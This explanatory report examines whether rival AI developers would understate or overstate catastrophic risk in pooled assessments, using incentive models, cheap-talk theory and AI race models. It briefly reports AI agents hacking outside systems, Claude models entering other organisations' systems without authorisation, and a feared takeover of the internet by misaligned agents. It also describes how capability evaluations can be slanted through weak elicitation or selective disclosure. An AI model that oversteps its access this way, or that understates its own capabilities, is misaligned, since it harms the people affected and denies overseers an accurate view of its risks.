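# Whether competing AI developers would understate or overstate catastrophic risk in pooled assessments

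## What are pooled risk assessments, and how could a developer slant one?

A pooled risk assessment combines the separate estimates of several competing developers into a joint judgement of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe means harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help, a cyberattack that cuts off power and water to a whole region, or a system that its makers can no longer switch off. The developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They are all asked because each knows things about its own systems that outsiders can hardly find out. But a joint finding of high risk would hurt some of them far more than others.

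No group of AI companies has yet publicly combined its members' risk probabilities into one figure. Any claim about how they would behave is therefore partly a forecast, though there is a good deal of evidence to base it on.

A developer's report is what it tells the pool. A developer understates a risk if it reports the risk as lower than its own honest estimate, and overstates it if it reports the risk as higher. It can do either through the figure itself or through its choice of evidence, tests and wording. Under a delay rule, a high pooled figure has a consequence set by agreement or law, such as holding releases for some months.

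A company with thousands of staff may not have a single honest estimate of a risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When safety staff and executives disagree, the company has at least two honest estimates, and someone has to choose which one it submits.

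### Why pool at all?

The usual argument comes from "The Unilateralist's Curse", a 2016 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too dangerous, but one member disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. In effect, the most optimistic member decided for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg assume that every agent cares only about the common good, so honest error can cause this outcome without any recklessness or greed.

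The effect grows with the number of developers. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would be a mistake, and each developer, judging alone, has a one-in-ten chance of concluding that release is fine. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten it is 65 percent. Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors overlap and the true chances would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of developers.

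Pooling replaces the lowest estimate with one nearer the middle as the basis for deciding whether anyone proceeds. Suppose five developers put the chance of catastrophe from a new class of model at 3, 8, 10, 13 and 16 percent, and all agree that anything above 5 percent is too much. The developer at 3 percent would go ahead if it acted alone, but if all five have committed to following the average, which is 10 percent, they all wait.

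Averaging works because honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, but it can't correct a bias that every developer shares. If each of the five divides its figure by three before reporting, the average falls to 3.3 percent and all five release. A stricter rule, under which any single high report stops everyone, lets the most pessimistic developer decide, or the one with the most to gain from a halt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg could set motive aside because their agents were altruists, an assumption that companies competing for the same customers can't make about each other.

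### Whose risk?

A figure like "10 percent" means little unless the reader knows whether it describes the risk from the developer's own model, a rival's model, or the whole field.

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own model, including training records, unreleased versions and incident logs, and outsiders can check very little of it. It usually has only a paying customer's access to a rival's model. An estimate for the whole field depends on guesses about what every other company will do, so no test of any one model can settle it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a judgement of roughly this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that some critics regard as competitive strategy. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

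That worry began with a single incident, in which a swarm of agents at OpenAI attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei argues that the incident should not be treated as one company's failure, since similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He may well be right, but a pooled assessment could still count the incident as evidence about OpenAI's model or about every developer's models. The choice matters because the risk estimate a developer would prefer depends largely on who has to wait after a high finding.

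### Slanting without lying

Reporting a false number is a crude and risky way to slant an assessment. Employees may reveal it, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Easier methods can slant a report even when every sentence in it is true.

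To assess whether a model can carry out a difficult step in a cyberattack, for example, the developer first chooses a test. If it wants a low figure, it can pick a test that demands tools the model doesn't have. For a high figure, it can pick a practice network with no defenders, or puzzles whose solutions are already on the web.

A developer could also slant an assessment through the amount of effort it puts into testing. Models rarely show their full ability at the first request, so testers have to draw it out with better instructions, extra tools and repeated attempts, a process known as elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts at a step. A tester who allows one attempt reports a 5 percent success rate, while a tester who allows fifty and counts the step as achieved if any of them works reports 92 percent. Both figures are accurate, but the larger is probably closer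 to what a patient attacker would experience. Someone who reads only the result can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to insufficient testing.

The developer then compares the result with a threshold, which it has often set itself. If the threshold is 50 percent, this model falls well below it with one attempt and well above it with fifty. The developer can also define the dangerous ability so strictly that no model reaches it for another year (for example, by requiring the whole attack, with no human help, against a well-defended target), or so loosely that an ordinary search engine would meet the definition.

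These choices compound. A developer might estimate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying a 40 percent chance that the model has the ability, a 50 percent chance that someone tries to misuse it, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail, which gives 10 percent. A motivated analyst could defend halving each factor, which would lower the estimate to 1.25 percent.

Selective disclosure happens after testing, when a developer chooses which results to share. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a full report on risks and harms would include: the results of internal and external safety evaluations, incidents that caused harm, near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception. A developer can leave out any one of these and still tell the truth about the others. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible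 Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy organisations alleged in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They cited no particular case and were arguing for mandatory audits, so their letter is better evidence of distrust than of concealment. Companies did disclose some of the incidents themselves. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Selective disclosure can also raise a risk estimate, as when a developer publishes its three most alarming transcripts and withholds thousands of dull ones.

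Wording matters most when an assessment gives no number. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic rated the danger "very low", though not quite negligible. One reader may take that to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Alarming language can be just as vague. Amodei's botnet warning is about what a swarm "could" do, which is compatible with almost any probability.

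A developer can slant an assessment through timing, without changing its content. It can publish an unwelcome finding a month after the release it concerns, or test an early version of a model and release a later one. It can also withhold a worrying result about the whole field until the week before a competitor's launch.

### What companies share as of December 2026

A working pool would need a common question, answers in the same unit, a method of combining them and a delay rule. The existing channels provide only parts of this.

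Published risk reports are the most familiar kind of risk assessment. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessment requirements first among five principles for federal legislation, and *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. But each company reports separately and on its own scale. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as "High" and "Critical", while Anthropic has graded some risks in words such as "very low". Nobody can average these ratings, especially since OpenAI's describe what a model can do and Anthropic's describe the chance of a bad outcome.

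In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Both relaxed some outer safeguards for the tests and published their findings that August. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the exercise as an example of joint testing, which can expose blind spots peculiar to one company. The two companies shared access and test results, such as how often a model went along with a harmful request, but neither gave a probability of catastrophe. Because the models were already on the market, no launch depended on the outcome, so the exercise is weak evidence of how candid the companies would be if one did.

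The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the standing channel between rivals. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The arrangement is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders can't tell how much information members share, though it is probably not much. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director testified that fear of antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to spot distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Distillation by Chinese companies threatens all the members, so if they hesitate to discuss that,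 a frank exchange about whose next model is too dangerous to release seems unlikely any time soon. The article, whose writers had drafted a legislative proposal on this subject, treats antitrust as the central obstacle but allows that competition and personal rivalries may also hold the companies back.

Embedded evaluators are newer. Amodei describes them as a team from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how they turn out. The model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September 2026, and Amodei writes that it had begun working with such evaluators by November. The information goes to the evaluator, not to competitors,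 but one organisation embedded in several companies could use the same kind of evidence to answer the same question about each. That might yield comparable estimates without relying on any company's own account. No such industry-wide arrangement exists yet.

The published terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not commit its signatories to exchange risk estimates. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have both an internal team and an independent external auditor check that the monitoring works. All the reports go to an independent committee of the company's own board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly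 to write safety standards and best practices, and a pooled assessment could conceivably grow out of those meetings. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. That seems generous, since an auditor who confirms that controls operate as intended may never form a view on how dangerous the model is.

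Researchers have proposed more complete designs. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers send risk assessments to governments, independent experts and one another, with commercially sensitive details of how they build their models going only to governments. Developers would receive assessments only if they contributed their own. This discourages free-riding, but a slanted contribution would presumably qualify as well as an honest one. Earlier, in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a delay rule they called coordinated pausing. When one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses, and the others pause related work once they are notified.

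In the United States, an agreement of that kind might be illegal, because competitors who jointly hold back products are restricting output. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would change this. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about listed AI risks, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and the loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down. Sharing this information would be voluntary. The bill would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided the companies first sent the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

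A company claiming the bill's exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which the bill defines to mean that any other purposes can play no more than an insubstantial part. A developer that exaggerated a danger to hold back a competitor would lose that protection if the exaggeration were discovered. But the choice of a harsh test or a low threshold would be much harder to expose than a false figure, and the public would have little chance to expose either because the bill exempts the notices from disclosure. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a joint delay that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall.

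For now this is a proposal. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists no action after the bill's introduction on July 23. In September, Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence policy bill.

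## When does a developer gain from a lower figure, and when from a higher one?

Suppose the companies had a lawful rule that delayed releases by six months if the pooled figure exceeded 5 percent. A developer deciding what to report would consider the catastrophe it might suffer if nobody waited, what it would lose by waiting, and which competitors would also have to wait.

The following model, which uses invented numbers, shows why a company might want a low figure under one rule and a high figure under another, given the same evidence. It is only an illustration, and is much cruder than the published models of AI races.

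### The break-even risk

Let p be the developer's honest estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that the delay would prevent. L is the developer's own loss if that catastrophe happens. C is the cost of waiting while rivals carry on, mostly lost sales and lost ground in the race, and G is what the developer gains because rivals wait. To the developer, the delay is worth

pL + G − C

and it prefers the delay when this sum is positive. That happens when p is greater than (C − G)/L, which is the developer's break-even risk.

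L is 100 in the cases below, so if a catastrophe would wipe out the company, a C of 12 means that waiting costs 12 percent of the company's value.

Assume that this one developer's report decides whether there is a delay and that nobody can check it. If its honest estimate is above both the 5 percent trigger and its break-even risk, it wants the delay and can get it by telling the truth. If its honest estimate is below both, it wants no delay and can avoid one by telling the truth. It has a reason to misreport only when its honest estimate lies between the trigger and its break-even risk.

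### Four cases

Suppose a rule stops only the leader, the developer with the most capable system. The leader loses 12 by waiting and gains nothing from its rivals, who keep working, so its break-even risk is 12 percent. If it believes the risk is 8 percent, it expects to save 8 and lose 12 by waiting, so it is 4 better off if it avoids the delay by reporting a figure under 5 percent.

If the same finding stops every developer, the leader still loses 12 by waiting, but it gets 9 back because no rival can use the six months to overtake it. Its break-even risk therefore falls to 3 percent. At an honest estimate of 4 percent, a delay would be worth 4 + 9 − 12 = 1 to the leader, but reporting 4 percent wouldn't trigger a delay, so the leader has a reason to report 6 percent.

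A follower (a developer that is behind) loses nothing if only the leader has to wait, and gains 6 from the chance to catch up. Its break-even risk is minus 6 percent, which is lower than any possible probability, so it wants the delay even if it thinks the leader's model is perfectly safe.

If everyone has to wait, the follower loses 8 and gets back only 1, perhaps because it needs sales soon to pay for its next model and has no lead to protect. Its break-even risk is 7 percent. If it honestly estimates the risk at 6 percent, it would rather release, so it understates the risk.

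| Who reports | Who waits | C | G | Break-even risk | When it misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Leader alone | 12 | 0 | 12% | Understates between 5% and 12% |
| Leader | Everyone | 12 | 9 | 3% | Overstates between 3% and 5% |
| Follower | Leader alone | 0 | 6 | Below zero | Overstates at any estimate under 5% |
| Follower | Everyone | 8 | 1 | 7% | Understates between 5% and 7% |

Whether each company understates or overstates the risk depends on which developers a high finding stops. If only the leader must wait, the leader understates the risk and the follower overstates it. If everyone must wait, both do the reverse. For the leader, the switch comes when G passes 7, because its break-even risk equals the trigger when G is 7.

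A developer also generally overstates the risk when it thinks the trigger is too high and understates it when it thinks the trigger is too low. For example, a leader with a break-even risk of 3 percent would overstate if the trigger were 5 percent. If the trigger were 1 percent, the same leader would understate when its honest estimate was between 1 and 3 percent.

In all four cases, the developer gains most from misreporting when its honest estimate is close to the trigger. A leader that would wait alone and believes the risk is 5.5 percent gains 6.5 by reporting 4.9, and one generous assumption could easily lower its estimate that much. If it believes the risk is 11.5 percent, it gains only 0.5 and has to cut its figure by more than half. Misreports should therefore cluster near the trigger, where they are hardest to tell apart from honest disagreement.

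### Who would have to wait in practice

The scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* comes closest to a rule under which everyone waits, but the other developers stop work only on models similar to the one that failed its test. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as similar, and the definition could decide whether a follower understates or overstates the risk. If the follower's own models don't count, it can keep working while the leader waits, so it wants a high figure whatever the evidence. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who have fallen behind "might even want to trigger a pause to catch up".

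A joint pause may also end sooner for some developers than for others. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a law or a prior commitment, the other companies would want to resume before the one whose model failed. If they resumed so early that the leader's gain from their waiting fell from 9 to 6, the leader's break-even risk would rise from 3 to 6 percent, and it would then have a reason to understate the risk.

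In a proposal that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule that would bind only the leader. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard doesn't think AI development should slow down, and he aimed the proposal at those who do, Anthropic in particular. Followers would gain from both the leader's restraint and the use of its best model, so each company would presumably argue that another company's model was the best.

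A company's own safety policy binds only that company. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the firmest promises of delay depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing. The promises are firmest when Anthropic would lose the least by waiting, and Anthropic itself judges whether those circumstances hold.

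Companies' public statements about a slowdown follow the same pattern. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic argues in the essay that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic is itself one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing development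 was "in everyone's interest".

All of this is consistent with a leading developer whose break-even risk falls when its rivals also have to wait. But it is weak evidence about motives, because a developer that cared only about safety would also rather pause jointly than alone.

American antitrust law affects which of these rules companies can adopt. Felstead argues that a lab that decides on its own to pause runs little of the legal risk of a joint agreement. If so, the easiest rule to adopt lawfully is the one under which a leader pauses alone and has the most to gain from a low figure. The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would change this. So would a statute ordering every developer to stop at a given level of danger, but in June Felstead saw no sign of one.

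### When waiting doesn't remove the risk

In the four cases, p is the risk that the delay would prevent. A developer's estimate of the total risk could be much higher, because the delay may not prevent all of it. Rivals may build an equally dangerous model in that time, or the developer may release the same model six months later with the same safeguards.

If a delay removes only half the risk and the developer reports the total risk, its break-even risk, measured on that total, doubles. A leader that waits alone then wants to release unless the risk is above 24 percent. For a leader under a rule that stops everyone, the break-even risk rises from 3 to 6 percent, so that leader switches from overstating to understating. The follower that gains from the leader's delay still wants a high figure, because its gain doesn't depend on the delay making anyone safer.

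Anthropic argues in its policy that a pause by one company could even increase the danger, because if one developer stops to put safety measures in place while others go ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The more careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, no risk estimate, however high, justifies pausing alone. The argument may well be correct in some circumstances, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and an outsider can't easily tell which mattered more to the company.

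A pool could reduce the confusion by asking each developer for two figures, the risk if releases go ahead now and the risk if everyone waits six months. The case for a delay depends on the difference between them.

### When the report is one of several

Few pools would let one developer's report determine the result by itself. If a pool averages five figures, a developer has to move its own by five points to move the average by one point. Suppose the honest estimates are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 percent, which average 5.4. The developer at 7 can bring the average under the 5 percent trigger by reporting slightly less than 5. If the honest estimates are 3, 8, 10, 13 and 16 percent, no developer could do this alone, because the average would still be 6.8 even if the developer at 16 reported zero.

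Averaging also gives developers a reason to misreport when a sole reporter would tell the truth. A leading developer that would have to wait alone might believe the risk is 3 percent. If its estimate alone decided the matter, it could report 3 percent and carry on. In a pool, it might fear that the other figures will be high and report zero to pull the average down. Similarly, a developer that wants a delay has a reason to report 30 percent when it believes the risk is 10 percent, to pull the average up.

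Under the stricter rule, a single high report stops everyone, so a developer that understates the risk avoids a stop only if all the others also report low figures.

### A developer that cares about other people

So far L has covered only the developer's own loss. A company can't lose more than it has, but a pandemic engineered with AI's help could cause other people losses far greater than any company's value. A developer that gives weight to those losses has a larger L, and because L is the denominator, the developer's break-even risk is lower.

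If L doubles to 200, the break-even risk for a leader that waits alone falls from 12 to 6 percent, so it understates only when the risk is between 5 and 6 percent. For a follower under a rule that stops everyone, the break-even risk falls from 7 to 3.5 percent. This is below the trigger, so the follower switches from understating to overstating.

At an L of 240, the leader that waits alone happens to break even at exactly 5 percent, so it has no reason to misreport. If its concern for others raises L to 1,000, its break-even risk falls to 1.2 percent, and it will want to exaggerate any honest estimate between 1.2 and 5 percent. It regards the 5 percent trigger as reckless and, unless it also minds deceiving people, will inflate its figure to get the delay it thinks the world needs. The pool then receives a wrong figure, even though the developer's motives are better than those of a company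 protecting its sales.

Concern for others can also increase the harm a developer sees in waiting, C. It may believe that its models will soon help cure diseases, or that it is the most careful company in the race and the world will suffer if it falls behind. If those beliefs raise C from 12 to 120 while L rises from 100 to 1,000, the break-even risk stays at 12 percent. An idealistic company and a greedy one could then submit the same low figure.

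### What a suspicious reader can still learn

A fixed trigger responds to the reported figure as it stands, whereas a regulator who knew the developer's interests would allow for them when interpreting it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information gets through when the listener allows for the speaker's bias and the speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker can make them without penalty and nobody can check them.

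Their model has a sender, who knows the facts, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender reports. Suppose a regulator can delay the release of an AI system by anywhere from zero to twelve months. Only the developer knows the right delay for its system, and to the regulator every length seems equally likely. The regulator wants to impose the right delay. The developer agrees that more dangerous systems need longer delays, but it always wants one month less than the right delay. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it prefers.

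Complete honesty can't last here. If the regulator believed every report, a developer that knew nine months was right would say eight. The regulator would learn to add a month, the developer would start saying seven, and the numbers would soon become meaningless.

A vaguer report can still be credible, such as one that says only whether the right delay is "short" or "long", with the dividing line at eight months. If the developer says "short", the regulator knows that the right delay is between zero and eight months and imposes four. If it says "long", the regulator imposes ten. A developer that knows nine is right would like eight, but lying would get it four, which is too short even for the developer, so it says "long" and accepts ten. The line has to be at eight because a developer that knows eight is right would like seven, which is halfway between four and ten, so it doesn't mind which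 word it uses. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the same result for the opposite case, in which the sender wants more than the receiver does.

With finer categories, neighbouring reports would lead to similar delays, and a small lie would get the developer almost exactly what it wanted. The gap in preferences limits how many categories can work. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states that k different messages are possible only if the gap is smaller than 1/(2k(k − 1)) of the whole range. On a twelve-month scale, if the gap is three months or more, the developer's report conveys no information and the regulator does best to ignore it. A gap of at least one month but less than three allows two categories. A third becomes possible below one month, and a fourth below half a month. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono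 and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

The categories also differ in width. If the developer wants a delay three-quarters of a month shorter than the regulator does, it can use three categories, covering zero to seven months, seven to eleven, and eleven to twelve. Its reports of low risk are therefore less precise than its reports of high risk. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on company disclosure, Smith similarly concludes that firms can be more precise when they are doing badly. If the developer wants a longer delay than the regulator does, the pattern reverses, and its reports of high risk are less precise.

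The developer's bias does not shorten its delays on average. In the example with two categories, the regulator imposes a delay of four months two-thirds of the time and ten months the rest, which averages six months, the same delay it would impose if the developer said nothing. The bias only makes the delays fit the models less well. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the facts are known, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most categories.

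A regulator who can only allow or delay a release is easier to sway. Smith analyses a choice between two actions and finds that the sender's own preferences determine the point at which it switches from one message to the other. The receiver can still find the messages worth following, even though doing so shifts the decision in the sender's favour.

Suppose the regulator thinks every risk from 0 to 20 percent is equally likely and wants a delay above 5 percent. A follower that must wait with everyone else says the risk is "low" whenever it is under 7 percent. The regulator knows this, but the average risk when the follower says "low" is 3.5 percent, so it allows the release. If the risk is between 5 and 7 percent, the follower therefore gets a release that the regulator would have delayed had it known the risk. A leader that would wait alone says "low" whenever the risk is under 12 percent.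 When it says "low", the average risk is 6 percent, so the regulator orders a delay whatever the leader says. A follower that wants only the leader to wait would always say "high", so the regulator learns nothing from it either.

When a reader knows about a developer's conflict of interest, a moderate conflict can distort the reader's decision more than an extreme one, because the reader is more likely to discount a report from a developer with an extreme conflict. A rule that applies mechanically to the reported figure removes this protection, since it makes no allowance for the conflict.

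### When misreporting has a price

Rival developers and regulators deal with one another repeatedly, which leaves more room for honesty than a single exchange. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to repeated exchanges. In the equilibria it describes, the receiver learns the truth and in return compromises, moving at most halfway from its own preferred choice to the sender's. In the twelve-month example, the regulator would learn the right delay each time and impose one up to half a month shorter. A similar bargain might help a pool, but it would be hard to enforce, because if a developer reports a 3 percent risk and no catastrophe follows, nobody learns whether the report was honest.

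A developer that misreports also risks leaks and legal penalties. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes that senders lose more from bigger lies, perhaps because of random audits or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender in the model still skews its report in the direction it prefers, and the receiver expects this and corrects for it. The correction hurts anyone who tells the truth, because readers who assume that developers halve their figures will take an honest 4 percent to mean 8 percent.

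In Kartik's model, reports get closer to the truth as senders lose more by lying. As that loss falls towards zero, more senders cluster at the most extreme claims. Kartik also cites experiments in which people communicated more information than cheap-talk theory predicts, so the most pessimistic results probably understate how much a report can convey.

Even a modest penalty for misreporting would change what developers report in some of the four cases. Suppose again that L is 100 and a single report is decisive, and that the expected penalty is 3, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Under a rule that stops everyone, neither the leader nor the follower can gain more than 2 by misreporting, so both tell the truth. A leader that would wait alone can gain as much as 7, and it still understates when its estimate is between 5 and 9 percent. A follower that wants only the leader to wait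 gains at least 6, so it still overstates whenever its estimate is below 5 percent.

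## How strong is the pull to understate risk, and what is the evidence?

A developer that reports a high risk in its own model and has to wait as a result immediately loses sales of the new model, while its staff and data centres cost as much as before. Customers who sign up with a rival in the meantime may not come back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that users' questions and corrections help a company improve its next version, and that people are reluctant to give up an assistant that has learned their habits. A developer can also build its next model faster if its engineers work with the best current one, so a rule that delayed sales but let staff keep using the model would harm the developer less than a rule that stopped both.

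A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. If a delay would prevent the harm but cost the company $10 billion, its shareholders do better if it releases the model.

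In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives several reasons why AI developers may take too little care, including this cap on losses and overconfidence among the founders of young companies. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article recommends compulsory insurance.) An overconfident founder who submits a low figure believes it, so they aren't understating the risk in the sense used here, but the figure still misleads the pool.

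A large enough catastrophe could kill executives and their families along with everyone else, which may make them more careful than shareholders' financial stakes alone would.

### How competition raises the risk a company will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a developer loses by delaying a month in a race. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a lab that waits a month while the others continue loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. Of that, 2.5 percentage points come from worse odds of winning, and the rest comes from receiving its income later.

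The lab's own delay affects only a third of the industry's danger, because the rest comes from the other two labs' systems. The lab therefore waits on its own only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when risks are small.) If a common rule makes all three wait, no lab's odds of winning change, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify waiting.

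In this calibration, the racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the true chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no strength of contest in the model would make labs race as fast as Gan assumes.

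Choi and colleagues model the decision to release a technology, with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is either safe or unsafe. A safe technology earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe if released, which costs the firm some multiple of that profit and usually costs society far more. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its technology is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run tests, which never flag a safe technology as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. If only one firm releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

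In the simplest case, the tests catch every danger. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm ten times its profit in one period. A firm with no competitor would then release an untested system only if the chance that it was unsafe were below 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

Now suppose the firm has a competitor. If the early firm keeps 75 percent of the market, the two periods matter equally, and the correlation between the two technologies' safety is 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that each firm will release its technology untested at any risk up to 11 percent, whatever the other does. Between 11 and 12.8 percent, each will release if it expects the other to, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the second period counts five times as much as the first, because an early lead lasts, the 11 percent threshold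 rises to almost 18 percent.

In this example, ignoring harm to outsiders raises the risk a firm accepts more than competition does. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, and in a catastrophe the firm loses 10 and society loses 1,000. Society would then want an untested release only if the risk were below 0.2 percent. A firm with no competitors that ignores outsiders' losses would accept a risk of up to 9.1 percent, and competition adds a few percentage points more. Gan finds that competition matters most, but Gan compares racing labs with what would be best for the labs themselves and leaves out outsiders' losses.

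Competition can also make firms too cautious to maximize their joint profits. When tests are unreliable and the technologies are similar, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether both are dangerous. When the risk is high enough, neither releases early, with or without competition. Both results assume that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system and carry on. If the first catastrophe were bad enough to ruin both firms, a firm could not safely learn about the risk by letting a competitor release first.

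In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. They assume that a catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one causes it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk goes up. Beyond a critical number, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

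A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI earns 30, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whoever builds it. With two equally matched firms, each can expect 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5. With five, each can expect 0.9 × 6 − 10 = −4.6, so all five would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out still faces the risk of catastrophe, with no chance at the prize, which leaves it with an expected −10. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda likewise explains that firms continue "because other firms are racing".

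Such a firm would want to understate the risk if it had to stop alone, but would welcome a high estimate that made all five firms stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI with the same catastrophe in every player's payoff. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when each player compares moving now with moving later, so even an enormous loss deters nobody. This holds only to the extent that one company's restraint doesn't change the danger. A company whose own model might cause the catastrophe does have something to gain by holding that model back.

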